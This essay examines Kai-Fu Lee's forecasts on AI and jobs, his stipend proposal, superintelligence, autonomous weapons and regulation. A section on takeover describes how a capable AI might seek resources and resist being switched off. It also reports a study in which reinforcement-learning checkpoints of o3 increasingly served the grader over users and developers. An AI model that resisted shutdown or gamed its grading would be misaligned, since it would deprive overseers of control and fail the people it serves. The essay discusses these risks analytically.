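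According to *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), the American labour market was starting to show signs of strain by December 2026, but mass joblessness had not appeared. The fifteen-year forecast in Lee's book runs until 2033, so a slow start does not refute it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has an explanation for the slow pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He separates inventing a technology from turning it into useful products and from getting people and organisations to adopt them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan does expect jobs to change radically, and says his framework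 might fail if AI began to improve itself.

Lee told Reese in 2018 that a company could "just plug it into the Cloud and the job is done". His own experience since then supports Narayanan. He told the Economic Club that he had never seen a traditional company adopt AI fast enough, and he now complains that most chief executives hand it to the IT department and leave it there. Lee's best answer is that new companies don't have to wait for old ones to reorganise. That is a good answer in principle, but his examples from 2018 have not yet replaced the staff of banks or restaurants.

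Forecasters also disagree about whether there will be a net loss of jobs. Ganglani cites a September 2026 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, which projects that the US economy will lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create 41 million. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job. These projections contradict Lee's prediction of a net loss but support his view that retraining will be hard.

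### The social investment stipend

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee discusses three remedies popular in Silicon Valley: shorter hours, retraining and redistribution. He thinks the first two are useful but not enough. The best-known form of redistribution is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen. Lee calls it a "painkiller", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He says its supporters wrongly assume everyone is like them. A successful entrepreneur might use the money to start a company, but a laid-off truck driver may retrain for another job that AI is about to take. Lee also thinks many people would feel useless without work, however much the government paid them.

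The support Lee proposed in 2017 depended on retraining or voluntary service. A year later he turned it into a social investment stipend, a government salary for people who do care work, community service or education. Care work would include raising young children and looking after an ageing parent, which families now do unpaid. Lee hoped that rewarding people for doing something useful would give them the purpose that a basic income does not provide.

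In 1991 Lee planned to leave his wife during the birth of their first child to finish a presentation, but the baby came early and he didn't have to choose, according to the Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*. Having lymphoma later led him to conclude that industrial society had "brainwashed" people into finding the meaning of life in their jobs, and that AI could free them from it.

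Lee drew this lesson as a rich man who could choose to work less. Someone who loses a call centre job gets the free time without the money. Lee makes much the same mistake as the entrepreneurs he criticises, though the stipend would at least provide an income.

To pay for it, he wanted high taxes on companies and individuals that grow rich from AI. In December 2026 he again proposed taxing the wealth AI creates and giving the proceeds to displaced workers. Wilkins describes this as a tax on AI laboratories to finance a displacement and retraining fund. Lee said in 2024 that employers could afford about six months of retraining, not four years, so a public fund would be useful for longer programs.

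The tax might not raise enough if it fell only on AI laboratories. Lee expects Chinese developers to give many of their models away while American companies take most of the profit. In that case, much of the gain in China would go to businesses that use AI, and the government would have to tax them too. Lee allowed for this in his 2017 piece by counting companies that adopt AI among the winners.

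### Pretend jobs and a currency for kindness

Two stories in *AI 2041* cast more doubt on such remedies. In "The Job Savior", companies specialise in finding new work for people displaced by automation. Imaginize.World's *A jobless future or a new workworld?* recounts that the government in the story has already tried a universal basic income, but people still despaired without a purpose. One company promises to place every worker it takes on, but the jobs turn out to be simulated, and the workers work hard without producing anything. They get a routine and a sense of being needed, but only while they believe the jobs are real.

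"Dreaming of Plenitude" is set in an Australia where goods are almost free. Citizens receive a Basic Life Card for food, housing and other needs, and can earn a second currency, Moola, by helping others. Shortform's *PDF Summary* presents the scheme as an experiment for a society where work is optional. Moola is supposed to reward love and belonging, but people start to chase it for status. The stipend could have the same problem, because officials would have to check who had really cared for someone, and people would learn to pass the check.

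Lee told the Economic Club in 2024 that his ideas for replacing money "probably will not work" and that he had offered them so that other people would think of better ones.

### Can care work employ enough people?

There is plenty of care work to do. In an article on the Sinovation Ventures website, Lee cites a World Health Organization forecast of a shortage of health workers by 2030. But he told Reese that many care jobs go unfilled because they pay badly and have low status. If millions of displaced workers applied for them, wages would fall further unless somebody intervened. When VentureBeat asked him about pay, Lee answered, "I don't think beggars can be choosers." That is hard to reconcile with his promise of a respectable salary.

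The labour organiser Ai-jen Poo also wants care work to be a safety net in an automated economy, but her plan, as described in The Fuller Project's *Ai-jen Poo’s big idea*, includes good pay and unions. Lee relies more on the state and on lower costs. He suggested to IEEE Spectrum that AI could diagnose patients while caregivers with four years of education instead of ten spent time with them. Medicine would become cheaper and employ more people, though these caregivers would presumably earn less than doctors do now.

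The American labour force is about 170 million people. If a fifth of them lost their jobs, which is within Lee's range, a stipend of $30,000 a year for each would cost about $1 trillion annually. That is nearly twice what the federal corporate income tax raised in 2024, and the government would also lose the income tax those workers had paid. The stipend would require an enormous tax increase, though AI might make the country rich enough to afford it.

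### Will people refuse care from machines?

Lee's plan also depends on people wanting human contact. He has long said that machines cannot love. In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, Lee imagines telling a smart machine that he is about to unplug it, and then sparing it. Unlike Lee, who resolved to spend more time with his family, the machine would not resolve to spend more time with other machines.

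Even if he is right, care jobs may not be safe, because that depends on what people will accept and can afford. For example, a lonely person may prefer a machine's company to having none.

His evidence about what people accept is thin. "Elderly people don't want a robot," he said at the Asia Society. In *AI Superpowers* he describes a friend who built a touchscreen device for old people and found that they mostly used the customer service button, because they wanted somebody to talk to. No machine at the time could hold a good conversation, so the story doesn't show that these people would have refused a machine that could.

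Lee has also contradicted himself on this. In February 2024 he told the Economic Club that AI characters "make wonderful friends because they don't lose their patience", and that many children would have them. A month later he said that AI could fake empathy, but that people would not accept it for at least 50 years.

Some of Lee's remarks suggest that people will accept AI in roles that depend on human contact. He told the Economic Club of New York that Character.ai, an app whose users chat with AI characters, had reached 100 million users in six months, faster than TikTok. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2019, he conceded that introverts, or people with something they don't want to tell a human, might use counselling apps, though he thought many others would refuse. His estimate then was that jobs depending on human contact would last at least a couple of decades, not 50 years. Character.ai's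 popularity makes a general refusal lasting 50 years look unlikely, though it doesn't show whether an 80-year-old would let a robot help her wash.

Lee has better reasons to think that some care jobs will last. Robots still lack the dexterity to handle a baby or a frail adult safely, and parents may insist on a person who can be held responsible for what happens to their child. These reasons apply more to nurses and nursery staff than to therapists and life coaches, whose jobs Lee also considered safe.

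### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Lee thinks poor countries face the worst of this. His Bloomberg article *AI Could Devastate the Developing World* (2018) describes two routes out of poverty. China used its large, cheap workforce to attract factories and then moved on to more advanced goods. India sold services such as call centres and software work to richer countries. Both routes depend on cheap labour, which is no advantage if machines are cheaper still. A growing population, which used to help, would then leave a government with more unemployed people to support.

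Such countries also have few AI companies to tax. Lee predicted in 2017 that they would become dependent on the United States or China, accepting welfare payments from one of them and, in return, letting its AI companies keep profiting from their people. By 2024 he was calling the situation "a disaster in the making" for parts of Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America. He suggested that educated workers there might earn money by judging language models' answers, but admitted that this would not replace 100 million jobs.

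Lee doesn't mention that poor countries could tax what foreign companies sell to their citizens, even if they have no AI companies of their own. India began taxing foreign companies' online advertising sales in 2016 but dropped the tax in 2025 during trade negotiations with the United States.

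## Why Lee dismissed superintelligence, and how his view changed

Lee wanted governments to concentrate on jobs, and for years he argued that fear of superintelligence distracted them from this. He made this argument in *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, which *Wired* published on 12 July 2017.

### The argument of 2017

The part of the essay about machines taking over has five steps:

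1. Machines could take over only if they had general AI. By this Lee means AI that teaches itself common sense, creativity and planning, and that also has self-awareness, feelings and desires.
2. Existing AI is narrow and stays "strictly under human control".
3. Nobody knows an engineering algorithm for general AI.
4. Getting there would take scientific breakthroughs that are unlikely for a hundred years, "if ever". People who predict a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, assume that the recent boom will continue without them.
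5. Job losses from narrow AI are certain, so they deserve the attention that superintelligence is getting.

Lee based the hundred-year figure on his long experience in the field, not on a calculation. Less than three weeks earlier, he had written in the *New York Times* that such machines might be "hundreds of years" away. In the *Wired* essay, he told readers that there was "no danger" of robots taking over, but near the end he asked whether he could guarantee that scientists would never make the necessary breakthroughs, and answered, "Not absolutely."

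Lee also played down the danger because, he wrote, people who expect machines to replace them may stop valuing what makes them human and so bring about the future they fear. Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, reports that Lee still thought too much negativity could make bad outcomes self-fulfilling. But fear can also lead people to prevent what they fear, and Lee's own warnings about unemployment would be pointless otherwise.

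In a 2020 Project Syndicate interview, *The Art of AI*, Lee was more specific, listing six abilities that AI lacked: learning in several domains, learning that does not depend on the domain, understanding natural language, commonsense reasoning, planning, and learning from a few examples. He said gaining them would take a string of advances at least as big as deep learning. He now treated self-awareness, love and a sense of beauty as a step beyond general AI, towards "emotionally intelligent robots", and no longer as part of it.

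### From many decades to five years

Lee told Project Syndicate that AGI was "still many decades away". Within months OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that had one of the six missing abilities, because it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. When Lee discussed AGI with TIME in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he said that "by some measures, we've already achieved it" and that by others it was "within grasp".

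Lee explained his mistake to The Economic Club of New York in February 2024. He had thought that "five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed", and had found it inconceivable that training a model to predict the next word would be enough. He said OpenAI had been right and had surprised 99 per cent of the AI community. In the same talk he mentioned AI's possible existential threats but put them aside: "all those are legitimate problems, but this is the Economic Club". He still spoke of "science fiction elements", but his position had softened since 2017, when he said that such fears had no engineering basis at all.

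Kazinform's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Lee defined AGI as AI that is better than 90 per cent of people at 90 per cent of tasks, and expected it in about five years. This definition doesn't require feelings. It is harder to meet than the measures by which AGI had already arrived in 2023, so the later date isn't necessarily a retreat. Lee didn't specify whether the tasks include plumbing and nursing, but if they do, meeting the definition may also depend on progress in robots.

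He told the same audience that the largest technology companies "really do not pay attention to the development of safe, controllable models" and were moving too fast to test them properly. He thought this could cause a crisis large enough to make the whole industry more cautious. In 2020 he had told Project Syndicate that engineers were "clearly focused" on safe and rigorously tested systems, although he was answering a question about self-driving cars.

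In early 2026, Lee told the *Financial Times* it was "almost certain" that a future bad outcome from AI would come from an American company, through misuse or an error that left a door open. He reasoned that these companies hurry because they expect the winner to take everything, and that their models are more advanced. In the slightly different Chinese translation he posted on NetEase, the harm comes *first* from American companies, and the error makes a program go out of control (失控).

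Lee's remark is about where harm would start, and he didn't estimate how likely or serious it would be. Even so, "almost certain" is too strong. By his own estimate, Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, so within about a year they should have the abilities that make American models dangerous now. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and no company can recall a model that strangers have downloaded. Lee's business gives him a reason to see the danger elsewhere.

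Lee does not appear to have withdrawn the 2017 argument outright. When he promotes *AI Native*, he describes control mostly as a management problem. According to Techsauce's *The first AI Native from Dr. Kai-Fu Lee*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk, he wants a person to answer for what AI workers do, since nobody can fire a machine or cut its pay. In December he said that people must become "master of AI", Ganglani reports. But making a manager answerable for a system does not give her the power to stop it. Supervising AI workers will also be hard if each has an IQ of 300, as Lee imagines.

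In the talk that Techsauce summarised, Lee said AI is growing so fast partly because AI systems can now train and improve other AI systems without waiting for people. He presented this as a business opportunity. People who worry about superintelligence consider it one of the most likely routes to superintelligence, because each generation of AI could build a better one before anyone had properly checked the last.

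### Does a takeover need feelings?

The first step of the 2017 argument is wrong, because people who fear a takeover don't usually expect machines to resent us. They reason that a capable system with a long-term goal will generally do better if it has more money and computing power, and if nobody switches it off. It may therefore try to secure those things whatever its goal is.

The machine that Lee imagined unplugging could resist without feelings if it had a task to finish and some way to interfere. Lee and Chen's own story "The Golden Elephant" describes a milder case, in which an insurer's system harms a family without having any feelings about caste.

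Some evidence now comes from real models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the effects of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when a grader scores its work highly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. So training can produce a model that puts its score ahead of the people it is supposed to serve, even if the model has no feelings. However, the researchers had planted the conflicting beliefs, and a model that pursues a high score is still far from being able to escape its owners.

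Paul Christiano thinks we may cover that distance soon. He is a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, so Lee could hardly dismiss him as one of the "self-appointed futurists" he complained about in 2017. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Christiano told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Højmark and colleagues found such a tendency, but we can't judge from their experiment whether three years is right.

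Lee's second step is no longer true of the technology. One language model can write software, discuss a diagnosis and plan a trip, and agents work on their own for long stretches. By 2025 Lee was complaining that companies weren't making their models controllable.

His third step was probably true when he wrote it, but it was much weaker evidence than he thought of how long the wait would be. The transformer was already a month old when his essay appeared. Engineers wrote an algorithm for predicting text without first working out how intelligence works, and training produced abilities they had not programmed. Lee had seen something similar on a small scale with Sphinx.

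If AGI was a century away, it was reasonable to work on job losses first. But Lee now expects AGI around 2030, before his fifteen-year forecast about jobs runs out, so by his own dates he can no longer treat it as a much more distant problem than job losses.

Sceptics have a better argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They extend Narayanan's point about slow adoption from jobs to AI's effects in general. Taking over the world would be an extremely open-ended task, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and its performance on tasks with verifiable answers.

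Unlike Lee's argument, this one still holds when a better model comes out. It is weaker for AI laboratories, which can use their own models at once without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Much then depends on whether the skills that models learn on tasks with checkable results, such as programming, carry over to deceiving people and making long-term plans. If they do, Christiano's fear is reasonable even if most offices are still struggling to adopt chatbots.

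Lee now draws a similar line between what AI can and cannot do. He told Beijing Daily that AI has no "right brain" for intuitive and creative thinking, but he used to say much the same about strategy.

### Autonomous weapons

Lee was much more alarmed about weapons. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, an *Atlantic* essay dated 11 September 2021, Lee (2021) ranked weapons that find, select and kill people without human involvement alongside gunpowder and nuclear arms. He asked readers to imagine that the 9/11 attacks had not needed suicide attackers.

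His first concern was the price. He estimated that an experienced hobbyist could build a small killer drone for less than $1,000, using free software and parts sold online. Ten thousand of them would cost $10 million, and he thought a swarm that size could in theory wipe out half a city. He said one such drone had nearly killed Venezuela's president in 2018, although by most accounts people flew the drones in that attack by remote control. Face recognition would also let an attacker pick out one person, or everyone in an ethnic group.

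Lee thought that the deterrence used for nuclear weapons would not work for autonomous weapons. A country that launches nuclear missiles can expect retaliation, but an attacker using autonomous weapons might be impossible to identify, or might be a terrorist group with no territory to strike. He also worried that one attack could set off a series of responses, perhaps ending in nuclear war, before any leader had time to think, because autonomous weapons react faster than people and don't understand the wider consequences of what they do.

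Lee found problems with all three of the usual remedies for autonomous weapons. Countries could require a person to approve every killing, but these weapons are valuable largely because they can kill without human approval, so a country that wanted to win would be tempted to cheat. Countries could ban the weapons, as they have banned blinding lasers and chemical and biological weapons. Lee thought those bans had worked fairly well, but the United States, Britain and Russia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. He did not list China among the opponents. China had said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Countries could also regulate the weapons, but they would have to agree on what counts as autonomous and find a way to inspect software.

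The war in Ukraine has confirmed what Lee said about price, since both sides now use cheap drones in huge numbers, although people still pilot most of them. It has not yet confirmed what he said about attribution or escalation. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed responsibility the same day, and Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons, though an anonymous attack might have led to a different outcome.

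Lee called these weapons a threat to humanity, even though he was describing narrow AI with no desires or common sense. In the essay, the lack of common sense is part of the danger. So by 2021 he had already accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe without the self-awareness he had required in 2017, as long as people built it and then couldn't stop what it started.

### Deepfakes, bias and other misuse

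*AI 2041* also covers less deadly harms. In "Gods Behind the Masks", a young video maker in Lagos is hired to make a deepfake, a realistic fake video, that no detector can catch. Lee explains that one way to make deepfakes is to train two neural networks against each other. One generates fake images and the other learns to detect them, so better detection also helps improve the fakes. He expects the contest between deepfakes and detectors to continue, much like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. To address the bias in "The Golden Elephant", he recommends that companies disclose where they use AI, check its data for unfairness and submit to audits.

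"Isle of Happiness" is about people who hand over all their personal data to an AI that is supposed to make them happy. Lee thinks such a system could be useful if people trusted whoever held the data. He also discusses methods that let AI learn from people's data while the data stays on their devices. These methods can prevent leaks, but they don't stop a government or employer from using what the AI has learned against the people whose data it learned from.

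Since ChatGPT, Lee has added biological weapons and election manipulation to his list. The interviewer at The Economic Club of New York asked whether open models would put such weapons within more people's reach. Lee replied that closed models might be more dangerous, because the public would depend on one or two companies to fight the bad actors, while open models let the well-meaning majority help. He compared open models to Linux, an operating system whose open code does not make it less secure.

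The comparison works reasonably well for software, where people who find a flaw can send everyone a fix within days, but badly for biology, because a vaccine takes months to develop and produce. 01.AI was publishing its own models at the time, so this was also a defence of its business.

### What he wants from governments

Lee doesn't trust companies to regulate themselves voluntarily. He told The Economic Club of New York that greed would lead AI companies to rationalise harmful behaviour, as it had in social media. He wanted governments to start with existing laws against fraud and false advertising. Companies could then write their own safety rules, provided the government required them to, measured the results and punished failure. He advised against new kinds of regulation for generative AI, because he thought officials probably couldn't understand the technology well enough to manage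 it.

By October 2025 he was asking for more, telling the conference Kazinform covered that people should be able to sue over the harm AI causes and that AI needed an accountability system like the one in finance. He gave the example of credit card companies, which start preventing fraud when they lose money to it. American law supports his point, since it limits a cardholder's liability for fraudulent charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to catch thieves.

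This should work best for harms that are common and easy to price, such as scams and unfair loan decisions, but it would do little about the worst outcomes. A company can't pay for a pandemic or the loss of half a city. Once the damages exceed what it can pay, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra, and after a takeover there might be no court to sue in. Bank supervision is a better model for these risks. Inspectors check a bank's books and can restrict its business before it fails. Lee has not said whether he wants AI companies inspected in this way before they release a model.

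Lee favours international cooperation on AI rules but expects little from a single agreement. He told Project Syndicate in 2020 that cooperation was "paramount" and that it was "naive" to think one set of global ethical standards would be enough. No institution has the authority to write such rules or the power to enforce them, and countries want different things from AI. They could still agree on something narrower than ethics. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the American company Anthropic warn about.

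Lee told The Economic Club of New York that he would even support a pause in AI development "if it could be implemented and reliably detected". He thought it couldn't, because inspectors would have nothing like nuclear material to look for and determined researchers would always find chips. His experience at 01.AI suggests that a pause on the most advanced models could be enforced, since he stopped training large models because of the cost. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is also hard to hide. But 01.AI had trained Yi-Lightning on only 2,000 chips, and an inspector could easily miss a project of that size.
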